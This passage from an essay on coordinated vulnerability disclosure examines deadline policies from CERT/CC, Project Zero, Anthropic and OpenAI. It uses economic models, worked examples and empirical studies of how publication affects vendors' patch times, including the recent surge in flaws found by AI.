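A vendor can also try to stop attackers from finding flaws by not publishing its source code. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that under ideal conditions this makes no difference. His paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starts from a standard model of software testing, in which progress slows because people find the easy bugs first. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance that the next hour exposes a flaw is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

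Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If this affected attackers alone, their chance per hour would drop to K/(λt). If the defenders have also been working without the source code, their t hours have achieved only as much as t/λ hours would have with it. Replacing t with t/λ gives K/t again, because the defenders have left more of the easier flaws for attackers. The vendor's own staff can read the code, but Anderson thought that this advantage would soon disappear because a few dozen employees do far less testing than tens of thousands of outside users.

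In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson listed the theorem's assumptions. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent and follow the same distribution, people must find them at random, and vendors must fix them immediately. He did not think real systems met these conditions, and he wanted the theorem to draw attention to how real systems differ from them.

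Vendors often don't fix flaws right away. One vendor spent all nine months that Anderson's team had given it before publication arguing about which department was to blame. Finding one flaw can also lead to related ones. The security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for some 20 years, and hardly anyone outside the payment industry had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity may have protected the banks for two decades, but it also let them build on a design that could not withstand scrutiny. Open code is at a disadvantage when somebody publishes a new type of attack, because attackers can quickly search it for places where the attack works, while testing a closed program takes longer.

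Anderson also gave an example in which attackers have the advantage whether or not the code is open. In it, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only about a thousand hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, and will almost certainly miss the attacker's. Anderson connected this with what he called Rescorla's "disturbing argument", since removing a thousand of a million flaws hardly helps, while announcing them exposes everyone who has not patched.

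The theorem assumes that flaws are fixed immediately, so it can't be used to decide what a finder should do with a flaw that hasn't been fixed yet. But it does undermine any general claim that either openness or closed code makes software safer.

### When hiding works

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, wanted to know why computer experts rejected "security through obscurity" when the military took the need for secrecy for granted. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Military secrecy suits cases where attackers would gain a lot and defenders little. Open-source practice assumes that attackers learn almost nothing new from disclosure, while outsiders improve the defences and spread them. Swire recommends considering controlled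 information sharing when both sides would gain a lot, and when neither would, the information might as well be public.

How much attackers gain depends on how often they can try. A hidden defence works best against a first attack, and badly when many attackers can try repeatedly with little effort, learn from each failure and share what they learn.

If a military base has a concealed trap on one of its approaches, publishing the trap's position would help only the enemy. Intruders cannot rehearse, and those who fall into the trap cannot warn the next group. What they learned would not get them into a different base anyway. The commander can tell the guards where the trap is without telling anyone else, and can order them to move it.

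The CDE flaw on Solaris differed in almost every respect. An attacker could install Solaris on a spare machine and crash the service a thousand times without anyone knowing. An exploit that worked there would work on other unpatched machines with the same setup, and the attacker could send copies to friends. Sun could not order its customers to install a patch, or warn all of them without also warning attackers. Keeping the flaw secret could protect users only until an attacker found it.

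Many systems lie between these two. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that anyone can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied, in a response Aitel quotes in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), that this is not true of software on somebody else's machine, because the attacker may have only occasional access to it. A vendor that runs its program as an online service can also watch for repeated attempts, so its position is more like the commander's.

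Secrecy is hard to manage even then, because the defender has to guess what attackers have learned. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders who underestimate this will assume they have weeks when they do not, and Swire agreed that attackers' knowledge was often hard to estimate. Aitel (2004) pointed to another difference from physical security, which is that people notice when somebody steals their chair but may not know whether somebody broke into their computer today. A vendor may therefore keep a flaw secret even though attackers have been using it for months.

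## The case for private reporting with a deadline

A private report with a deadline is a compromise between full disclosure and secrecy. The vendor gets time to fix the flaw before it becomes public, but knows when that time will end. How well this works depends on how long the vendor gets and whether it believes the finder will publish at the deadline.

### From 45 days to 90

CERT/CC used to wait for vendors before it published anything, which had annoyed Littlefield and other readers of Bugtraq. It gave up that practice in October 2000 and announced the change on Bugtraq. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) wrote that from 9 October the centre would disclose flaws 45 days after the initial report, even if vendors had neither a patch nor a workaround. It might publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required a change to an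 established standard. It would tell vendors its plans and negotiate another date if necessary. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code, so attackers would have to do some of the work themselves.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains the rule almost word for word. CERT/CC doesn't set a deadline of 30 or 15 days because it thinks 45 is already hard for a large organisation, and that a shorter deadline "won't realistically help the problem". It publishes even unpatched flaws because, in its experience, people who see no responsible way of getting a flaw published often feel they have to publish it themselves to force the vendor to act. Schneier wanted the threat of publication because it hurries vendors. For CERT/CC, the deadline also gives finders less reason to publish a flaw immediately, since they know it will be public in 45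 days.

CERT/CC can extend the deadline for difficult fixes, though, so a vendor with a good reason for delay could hope for more time. It also does not promise to publish every flaw it hears about.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, started in 2014 with a deadline twice as long and was much less willing to change it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that its customers might suffer because Project Zero insisted on its deadline. The complaint was fair about that flaw, because the patch was ready and publication could not have brought it forward. Any benefit would have come later, from vendors who now knew that Project Zero would enforce its deadlines. Within weeks, however, the team added a grace period of up to 14 days for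 vendors with a patch on the way.

By 2021 this had become the "90 + 30" policy described in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). Vendors had up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and Project Zero then held back the details for another 30 days so that users could install the patch.

### Why a vendor waits too long

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out the economics of deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a vendor learns of a flaw and chooses t, the time it takes to release a patch. C(t) is the cost of producing the patch, which falls as the vendor allows itself more time, because hurrying means paying overtime and taking programmers off other work. L(t) is the loss that customers can expect from attacks, which rises the longer they wait. The vendor bears only a share of that loss, a, through lost sales and a damaged reputation.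 It therefore picks the t that minimises

C(t) + aL(t).

The cost to society is C(t) + L(t). If a is less than 1, the vendor counts everything it saves by waiting but only part of the harm, so it patches later than would be best for society.

A finder cannot change a, but can change L, because attackers who have read about a flaw do more damage than attackers who still have to find it. A vendor that expects publication on a certain day has a good reason to finish the patch by then. Arora and colleagues conclude that policymakers should give the vendor less time than it would choose. Sometimes the patch comes out exactly on the deadline.

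The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a patch released on day t costs the vendor 900/t, that customers lose 10 a day once attackers know about the flaw, and that the vendor bears a tenth of this loss. While the flaw is secret, attackers have a 1-in-300 chance of finding it on any given day, so the chance that they know about it by day t is t/300. All losses stop when the patch comes out.

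If the finder publishes at once and the vendor takes t days to release a patch, customers lose 10t before it arrives. The vendor's share of that loss is t, and the patch costs 900/t, so the vendor minimises 900/t + t by taking 30 days. The patch then costs 30 and customers lose 300.

If the finder tells only the vendor and sets no deadline, the expected loss on day t is 10 × t/300. The total through day t is t²/60, of which the vendor bears t²/600. The vendor now minimises 900/t + t²/600 and releases the patch on about day 65. Customers' expected loss is about 70, far less than under full disclosure, even though they wait more than twice as long for the patch.

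Suppose the vendor has a 30-day deadline. On day 30, waiting one more day would save it about 1 in patch costs. If the flaw stayed secret, the delay would cost the vendor only 0.1, so it would wait. But the finder is about to publish, which raises the vendor's share of the loss to 1 a day. The vendor then gains nothing by waiting, so it releases the patch on day 30.

| Policy | Patch released | Cost of patch | Expected customer loss | Total |
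|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 30 | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| Private report, no deadline | Day 65 | 14 | 70 | 84 |
| Private report, 30-day deadline | Day 30 | 30 | 15 | 45 |

The deadline gets the patch out as early as full disclosure does, but for most of those 30 days attackers probably don't know about the flaw. No other patch date would bring the total below 45 in this example, so 30 days is the best possible deadline. With these numbers, the best date for society happens to be the earliest date a vendor can be pushed to, but the two can easily differ.

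The example leaves out the patch gap. Attacks on customers who patch late happen under all three policies, so counting them would add to every row of the table without changing the order much. The example also leaves out Rescorla's alternative of not telling even the vendor, for which these attacks matter a great deal.

### Why the vendor has to believe the threat

Suppose day 30 arrives and the vendor needs five more days. If the finder publishes anyway, customers lose 50. If the finder waits, customers can expect to lose only about 5, because attackers probably have not found the flaw yet. A finder who cares about these customers will be tempted to wait.

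The vendor can make the same calculation. If it concludes that the finder will always wait for a patch, the deadline stops mattering and the vendor goes back to patching on day 65. So the finder has to be willing to publish at the deadline, as Project Zero did to Microsoft, even when that looks wrong in the case at hand, because of the effect on later cases. A team that reports hundreds of flaws can build a reputation for doing this, as can a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Somebody who reports one flaw in a lifetime has no chance to build that reputation and may do better to go through a coordinator.

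The threat of publication matters less in another economic model. In *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (2007), Huseyin Cavusoglu, Hasan Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan studied a vendor that may decide never to release a patch. They found that the best policy always leads a single vendor to release one, but not because of the threat of publication. In some cases, the way to get a patch is to set no time limit.

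In Arora's model the vendor always patches, so a deadline can only make it patch sooner. A vendor that can choose not to patch compares the cost of the patch with the harm it would still prevent. If the vendor cannot finish before the deadline, much of the harm will be done by the time the patch is ready, and some customers will have found other ways to protect themselves. A rushed patch may then not be worth the money, though a patch written without a deadline would have been. Which model fits better probably depends on the vendor. Microsoft could hardly have left a published Windows flaw unpatched, but a small company might do so with an old product it no longer sells.

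Cavusoglu and colleagues also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, as the one in CDE did, even the best policy may not get a patch from all of them. When it does, the best deadline falls between the ones that would suit each vendor separately, so a coordinator should not simply wait for the slowest. In the CDE case, any date between Caldera's patch and HP's would have been too late for one company's customers and too early for the other's.

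### Shorter deadlines from 2027

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that they would shorten their deadlines. They gave much the same reason, that attackers with AI models are now more likely to find a flaw while the vendor is still working on it.

Under a new rule that took effect on 13 November, Project Zero publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days for installing patches, because Silvanovich thinks attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Oddly, if a vendor fixes a flaw within ten days, the details will at first stay private for longer than under the old policy, until day 90 instead of around day 40.

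Silvanovich's other reason is workload. In some products, her team used to find a few flaws a year and now finds several a week. Under the old policy, it often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether the vendor had really fixed a single flaw. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the disclosure date, so a computer can run the schedule. This also makes the threat of publication more believable, since a vendor has nobody to ask for a delay.

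A few exceptions remain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has already published the details, and it will do so if the vendor asks. It still expects to make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces shorter deadlines for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. The deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer, the person or group looking after an open-source program, does not answer the first report, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Flaws under active attack keep their seven-day deadline. Anthropic argues that the old norms assumed people would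 fix flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. It no longer believes either assumption and says it is seeing more rediscovery, though it gives no figures.

In the worked example, this amounts to a higher discovery rate. If attackers now have a 1-in-100 chance each day of finding the secret flaw, the best patch date moves from day 30 to day 21. But if the finder set a 21-day deadline, this vendor would miss it. Even with the flaw public, working until day 30 would be cheaper for the vendor, because it bears only a tenth of customers' losses in the meantime.

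| Policy, with faster discovery | Patch released | Cost of patch | Expected customer loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report, no deadline | Day 45 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Private report, 30-day deadline | Day 30 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Private report, 21-day deadline | Day 30 | 30 | 112 | 142 |

The 21-day deadline does more harm than having no deadline, since it gives attackers nine days with a published flaw and no patch. CERT/CC has said that going below 45 days would not realistically help, presumably based on experience of this kind. Faster attackers are therefore a reason for a shorter deadline only if vendors can be made to meet it. In the example, the vendor would meet the shorter deadline if patching cost half as much, or if the vendor's share of the loss were roughly doubled.

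When Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often, their main worry was similar, that a sudden change could reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving how they produce patches. Project Zero agreed that secrecy still has some value in the short term, so it is shortening the deadline in steps. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly vendors improve over the next 13 months. Silvanovich calls the schedule "challenging but realistic", but the date of each step is fixed in advance, regardless of how many vendors met the previous deadline.

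The vendors had two subtler objections. One was that a very tight deadline would make them fix Project Zero's flaws before more serious ones that other people had reported. Arora's model can't account for this because it includes only one flaw. A company with a thousand open reports and a fixed number of programmers can speed up one fix by delaying another, and statistics on deadlines won't count the customers harmed by the delay. The other objection was that vendors who cannot meet a deadline may stop trying, which is similar to what Cavusoglu and colleagues found in theory. Project Zero hopes that its schedule will instead lead vendors to fix all their flaws faster. This is more plausible if vendors make general improvements, such as automated testing, than if they just assign a team to whatever Project Zero sends.

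Anthropic is trying to make the deadline easier to meet. It includes guidance with each report and, where possible, a patch or a temporary protection, and it agrees on a pace with maintainers before reporting many flaws to one project. It will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. In the example, a ready-made patch lowers C(t), which helps if the vendor is short of programmers but helps less if testing takes most of the time.

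The two policies also differ on whether severity should affect deadlines. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity affects how much harm an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. This is true, but the best date in the model depends on both the harm and the likelihood of discovery. In the original example, tripling the daily loss moves the best date from day 30 to day 21, just as tripling the discovery rate does. This time the vendor would meet a 21-day deadline, because its own tenth of the loss has also tripled. On that reasoning, Anthropic is right to set shorter deadlines for the worst flaws. Project Zero could answer that it reports only substantial flaws, and that severity ratings would lead to the kind of negotiation it wants to eliminate.

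Anthropic also has a credibility problem. It acknowledged in the same announcement that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, although its policy called for publication. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days. The extension is considerate to volunteers who may be swamped with reports, but a vendor that has seen one deadline pass without publication may doubt the next.

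### Finders who set no date

OpenAI expected the same flood of flaws but drew the opposite conclusion. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI would leave its disclosure timelines open-ended by default because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might take more collaboration and time to fix. Anthropic and Project Zero, by contrast, now think mostly about how long a flaw will stay secret.

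OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) leaves it some leverage. OpenAI usually publishes only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer, but it may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if nobody answers, or if the recipient has not acted "with appropriate diligence". Because the policy sets no deadline, a cautious vendor may hurry, but a vendor inclined to delay can always assume it has a few more weeks.

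Red Hat, which sells and supports a version of Linux, relies on embargoes. During an embargo, only the finder, the project that maintains the code and a few trusted partners know about a flaw, and they hide the fix and usually the flaw's existence until an agreed date. Open-source software needs this kind of coordination more than most software because many companies ship the same code. If one company publishes its patch early, as Caldera did in 2001, it exposes the other companies' customers.

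Emily Fox defends the practice for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), using a popular nickname for the surge in AI-found flaws. She argues that the speed at which AI finds flaws and writes exploits should not override a process built on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish article, spells out the reasoning. However quickly flaws are found, specialists still have to check that each one is real, judge how much it matters, write a reliable fix and tell operators what to do. This is a good argument against assuming that vendors can patch flaws twice as fast because finders can find them twice as fast. It is less useful for deciding how to deal with attackers, who will not wait for the specialists to finish.

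Calif, a security firm, used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large majority of websites by some estimates. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another firm, Wiz, independently discovered and reported that flaw and a second one. OpenAI, PHP's maintainers, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others spent two months under embargo preparing patches and protections before the public announcement on 21 October 2026. A 30-day deadline would have expired about halfway through that work.

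Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the effort in some ways a model for how researchers and AI companies can work together, but writes that the process broke down "at the moment of truth". The group had meant to keep everything quiet until it could release the patches and the news together, and almost did. Companies then scrambled to patch. Many websites had gone offline beforehand as a precaution, so their operators evidently knew something was coming. Even so, the embargo held for most of two months, longer than the CDE vendors kept theirs within a much smaller group.

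*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a standard procedure that OpenAI proposed based on this experience. The maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around it. They then tell organisations that can protect many others, such as companies that host websites or filter malicious traffic. They tell governments next, then a wider group of distributors and operators. The public learns of the flaw when the patch is out. Maintainers decide who hears early, and should consider how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret.

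Each additional party told about a flaw early can protect more users but can also leak it, as Levy warned about CERT's early-warning alliance. Cavusoglu and colleagues found that warning selected users early does not necessarily leave society better off. OpenAI accepts that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and it plans to set a new timetable if the secret leaks, attacks begin or work on the fix stalls. It does not yet claim to know how long the whole period should last, and has asked maintainers and operators.

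Filippo Valsorda thinks much of this effort is becoming pointless. When he led the security team for Go, a programming language from Google, he taught new colleagues that they owed a quick and courteous answer to anyone who reported a flaw privately, because that person was giving them a rare insight and keeping it from attackers. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda 2026), he argues that neither the insight nor the secrecy is worth much now, because maintainers and attackers can both get similar findings from an AI model. He concludes that embargoes and coordination matter much less than they did.

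If he is right, deadlines also lose most of their purpose. In the worked example, when attackers know about the flaw from the first day, the harm to customers is 300 under any policy, and the vendor patches on day 30 even without a threat of publication. But Valsorda also writes that the hard part now is telling which of a model's many suspected flaws are real, and that attackers probably have the same problem. A published report confirming a flaw would solve it for them. So keeping a confirmed flaw private still seems to have some value, at least until models get much better at checking their own findings.

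### What hurried patches cost

Sometimes a patch breaks the program it is meant to fix. The vendor may write the patch too quickly, or customers may install it without testing it first.

Organizations do have more patches to install. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite a count of more than 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed between January and 13 November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that a single AI model had found. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

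That month a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Experts told The Straits Times that the rush of emergency patches was now a major cause of some outages. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that patching could cause "short-term disruption". In a more cautious Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and that racing to patch can cause glitches of its own. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected. In an earlier version of the report, Grantham-Philips and colleagues wrote that Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade, which may have been unrelated to security.

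Hurried patching probably caused some of the disruption, but nobody has established how much, and nobody has traced an outage to a disclosure deadline. Companies hurried because they feared attacks, and they would have done so even if no finder had set a deadline.

Deadlines can still add to the hurry, and Project Zero's are more likely to do so than Anthropic's. Suppose a vendor with a 30-day deadline releases its patch on day 28. Project Zero would publish the details two days later, leaving a bank only that long to test the patch before installing it. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch is available before it shares full technical details, down from 45. If Silvanovich is right that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch anyway, the extra time doesn't protect the bank, but it would help if attackers needed even a week or two to do so.

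Broken patches also make the best deadline longer, because the vendor pays for its own overtime but customers bear most of the disruption. If hurrying costs customers as much as it costs the vendor in the original example, which adds another 900/t, the best deadline moves from 30 days to about 38.

However, Arora and colleagues found that a longer period of secrecy does not always lead a vendor to produce a better patch, since the vendor may start later or spend less. As an alternative, some vendors are experimenting with temporarily switching off the faulty part of a program while they repair it. Silvanovich encourages vendors to prepare for such measures, which can protect users within hours and leave time for testing, as long as users can manage without the disabled part.

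## Does publication make vendors fix flaws faster?

Full disclosure and disclosure deadlines both assume that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. Schneier believed from experience that it did and Ranum saw no improvement, but neither had measured the effect. Ashish Arora, who co-wrote the economic model of deadlines, worked with three colleagues on the best-known attempt to measure it.

### Counting days instead of flaws

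In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied how the hazard rate for patches changes once a flaw is public. The hazard rate is the chance that a vendor releases its patch on a given day if it has not already done so. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, covering 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003. The same flaw often affected several vendors, so the records gave 1,429 pairs of a flaw and a vendor.

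Publishing a flaw raised the chance of the vendor releasing a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. Immediate publication brought the patch about 35 days earlier. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and vendors generally dealt with severe flaws sooner.

A simple comparison of average patch times is biased against publication because of how the flaws are grouped. Vendors took less time to patch flaws that stayed unpublished until the patch than flaws that became public first. But a flaw could stay in the unpublished group only if the vendor patched it before anybody published it. That group therefore contains only patched flaws, and slow cases move to the other group as soon as somebody publishes them.

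Comparing patch times for flaws fixed before and after publication can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance each day of patching any given unpatched flaw, finders publish every unpatched flaw on day 45, and publication has no effect. Out of 100 flaws, the vendor patches about 60 before publication, after 20 days on average, and the other 40 after 95 days on average. The comparison would wrongly suggest that publication delays patches by 75 days.

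A hazard model avoids the mistake by treating each flaw as secret until the day of publication and as public from then on. The 60 flaws with early patches were secret for a total of 1,200 days and the other 40 for 45 days each, for a combined 3,000 days. After publication, those 40 flaws went unpatched for another 2,000 days in total.

| | Days without a patch | Patches | Patches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
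| Secret | 3,000 | 60 | 0.02 |
| Public, if publication has no effect | 2,000 | 40 | 0.02 |
| Public, if publication multiplies the rate by 2.5 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |

The first two rates are equal, as they should be. In the last row, publication cuts the average time to fix the published flaws from 95 days to 65, but comparing averages would still make them look 45 days slower to fix than the unpublished ones.

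If a vendor has the same chance of fixing a flaw each day, a saving of 35 days fits an average fix time of about 58 days without publication and 23 with it. Arora's model was more complicated, but the two main estimates are at least compatible.

An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner and described vendors as "137% more likely to patch due to disclosure". The percentage almost certainly refers to the chance of a patch on any given day, not to the share of flaws that are ever patched. That would make the daily chance 2.37 times as high with disclosure, so this estimate hardly changed between the versions.

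### How solid is the estimate?

The result rests on fewer than 1,429 useful comparisons, because in about two thirds of the pairs the flaw became public immediately, leaving no secret period to compare with the public one. Few flaws stayed secret until they were patched. The pairs also aren't independent, because publishing a flaw exposes every vendor that has it.

Finders also chose which flaws to publish, and their reasons could bias the estimate in either direction. If finders publish because a vendor has ignored them, the public group contains more slow vendors, and publication looks less effective than it is. Publication looks more effective than it is if finders post simple flaws, which are quicker to fix, on Bugtraq and take complicated ones to CERT/CC. The same happens when a coordinator waits to publish until the patches are nearly ready, or when a vendor's own patch notice makes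 a flaw public, as Caldera's did with the CDE flaw.

Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC did not handle. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors and that its analysis was useful to them. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline may be another reason. It was in force for most of the period, so many vendors with a "secret" flaw already knew that publication was coming. The measured effect of publication would probably have been larger if the comparison had been with secrecy that had no end date.

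Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) is a blogger's reanalysis of data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team shared. The blogger gives the US National Vulnerability Database as the source, so this may be the second data set that Arora and colleagues used to check their result. In the raw data, public flaws again went longer without a patch. The blogger thought that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. Using a hazard model, he concluded that patches took 35% longer for privately reported flaws, or 63% longer in a later version of the model.

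He seems to have read the model's result backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch, and the coefficient for private reports was positive. If he describes the variable correctly, vendors on average patched privately reported flaws faster. The difference also varies by year. His coefficients imply that, at average severity, a privately reported flaw had 2.8 times the daily chance of a patch of a public one in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002, and 0.7 times in 2003. He called the quality of the model "very poor", so these figures do not refute Arora's result. They do not confirm it either, though Shape of Code appears to present them as confirmation, and they give reason to doubt that a single multiplier fits every year.

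Publication probably sped up patches in the early 2000s. Arora's team found the effect in two data sets, and it is what one would expect if vendors dislike bad publicity. The figure of 35 days is much less certain.

### What publicity costs a vendor

Rahul Telang, one of Arora's co-authors, studied how bad publicity affects vendors' share prices. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), he and Sunil Wattal found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when a flaw became public. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million, far more than most patches cost. Small vendors and vendors in competitive markets lost more.

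Investors also punished a vendor more heavily if it had no patch ready, which gives it a reason to finish before a deadline.

Investors can't still be reacting this way to every flaw. If Microsoft's shares had lost 0.6% for each of the more than 1,200 flaws it fixed in November 2026, they would have become almost worthless. Telang and Wattal took their announcements from national newspapers and sources such as CERT/CC, at a time when a single flaw could be news. Investors presumably now treat most flaws as routine, though an unusually embarrassing one may still hurt a company's shares.

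*Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors also patched faster under legislative pressure. The study applied a similar statistical model to records from vendors' websites, the National Vulnerability Database and the US government's computer emergency team. It also found that vendors gave priority to flaws that let attackers read or alter data over flaws that let them knock a system offline. The legislation finding doesn't show that publication works, but it fits the idea that vendors are slow partly because little forces them to hurry. It also suggests that governments could get faster patches without revealing flaws to attackers.

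### The threat on its own

Arora's estimate describes what vendors do after a flaw becomes public. A deadline is meant to make them fix the flaw while it is still secret, and if it works well, the finder rarely has to publish an unpatched flaw. The best evidence for this comes from finders who set deadlines.

According to a Google Project Zero policy document (2019), the team's researchers had previously reported flaws without a deadline for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaws. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch.

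That is a big improvement, but the team gives no detailed figures for the earlier period, and much else changed in the industry. It reports that one unnamed vendor became 40% faster at fixing flaws in the same product over seven years, and that another responded to the policy by releasing security updates twice as often.

Vendors seem to work towards the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws since Project Zero added its 14-day grace period in February 2015, 298 had no patch by day 90, and vendors fixed 238 of these in the next two weeks. An unpatched flaw therefore had about an 11% chance of being fixed each day in those two weeks, compared with an average of 2% over the first 90 days. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because a programmer who has worked on a patch for three months is usually closer to finishing than one who has just started.

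The grace period also accounts for most of the improvement in the team's record. Vendors met the deadline for about 83% of flaws before February 2015. Since then, they have fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% during the two-week grace period.

Schoen (2022) reports that vendors' average time to fix Project Zero's flaws fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. About two thirds of that fall came from a mixed group of smaller vendors, and Schoen warns that the team may have been looking at different products. Differences between companies were much larger. From 2019 to 2021, Linux took 25 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83, while Oracle took 109 on only seven flaws. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly patch schedule explains why it was slow and used the grace period so often.

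Schoen adds that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they know the team will publish. He is warning against applying the figures to the whole industry, but deadlines are meant to have this effect. Some of the speed may come from delaying other people's reports. Project Zero understands that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

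The latest figures look weaker. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list that the team updates weekly, showed that vendors had closed 57 of that year's reports in an average of 48 days. That average is too low, because another 44 reports were still open and less than 90 days old, and the slow ones among them will raise it. Counting only the 46 reports whose 90 days had run out is fairer. The table also includes the second half of 2025, from Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*.

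| Reports | Number | Closed within 90 days | Closed on days 91–104 | Later or still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% | 7% | 13% |

The two recent rows may include a few reports that vendors closed without a fix. Six of the 2026 reports were still open after their deadline. Samsung was two days late on one. The other five concerned Google's Android and Pixel products, and Google had known about two of those flaws since 17 March. Google, which runs Project Zero, was the only company that had gone past the grace period, so the threat of publication has worked least well on Google in 2026.

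In July 2025 the team began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The figures do not show that this mild publicity made vendors fix flaws faster, but 38 reports are too few for a fair test, and the team's targets change all the time.

Comparing deadlines of different lengths is another way to look for the effect of a threat. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors with a 120-day deadline. *SoK* (2026), a study of how AI is changing the search for flaws, sampled 1,417 of the Initiative's advisories. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure is based on only 28 fixed cases.

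So vendors seem to take longer to fix flaws when a finder gives them more time, as the cost model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* would predict. The comparison is rough because the two finders report different flaws, and Project Zero's figures are averages while the Zero Day Initiative's are medians.

A before-and-after comparison gives a more direct measure of how the threat of publication affects vendors. The Zero Day Initiative introduced its first deadline, of 182 days, in 2010. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) found strong evidence that the deadline made vendors produce fixes sooner, but also that more flaws became public without a fix. It also found indirect evidence that deadlines of 45 and 60 days might not be practical. Project Zero and Anthropic are now planning deadlines at least that short for most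 of the flaws they report.

Some vendors ignore both the threat of publication and publication itself. Ruohonen and colleagues read 4,867 entries in a public archive of exploit code that mentioned contact with a vendor or disclosure. Many of the vendors had neither replied nor released a patch, and some still had not done so after the exploit was public. Vendors that gave a reason often said that the product was too old to support or that the problem was not a flaw. One confirmed the flaws but had "no time to fix them". All these cases ended with a published exploit, so the archive probably overrepresents stubborn vendors, though those are the vendors that publication is supposed to push into fixing flaws.

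### Online services and volunteers

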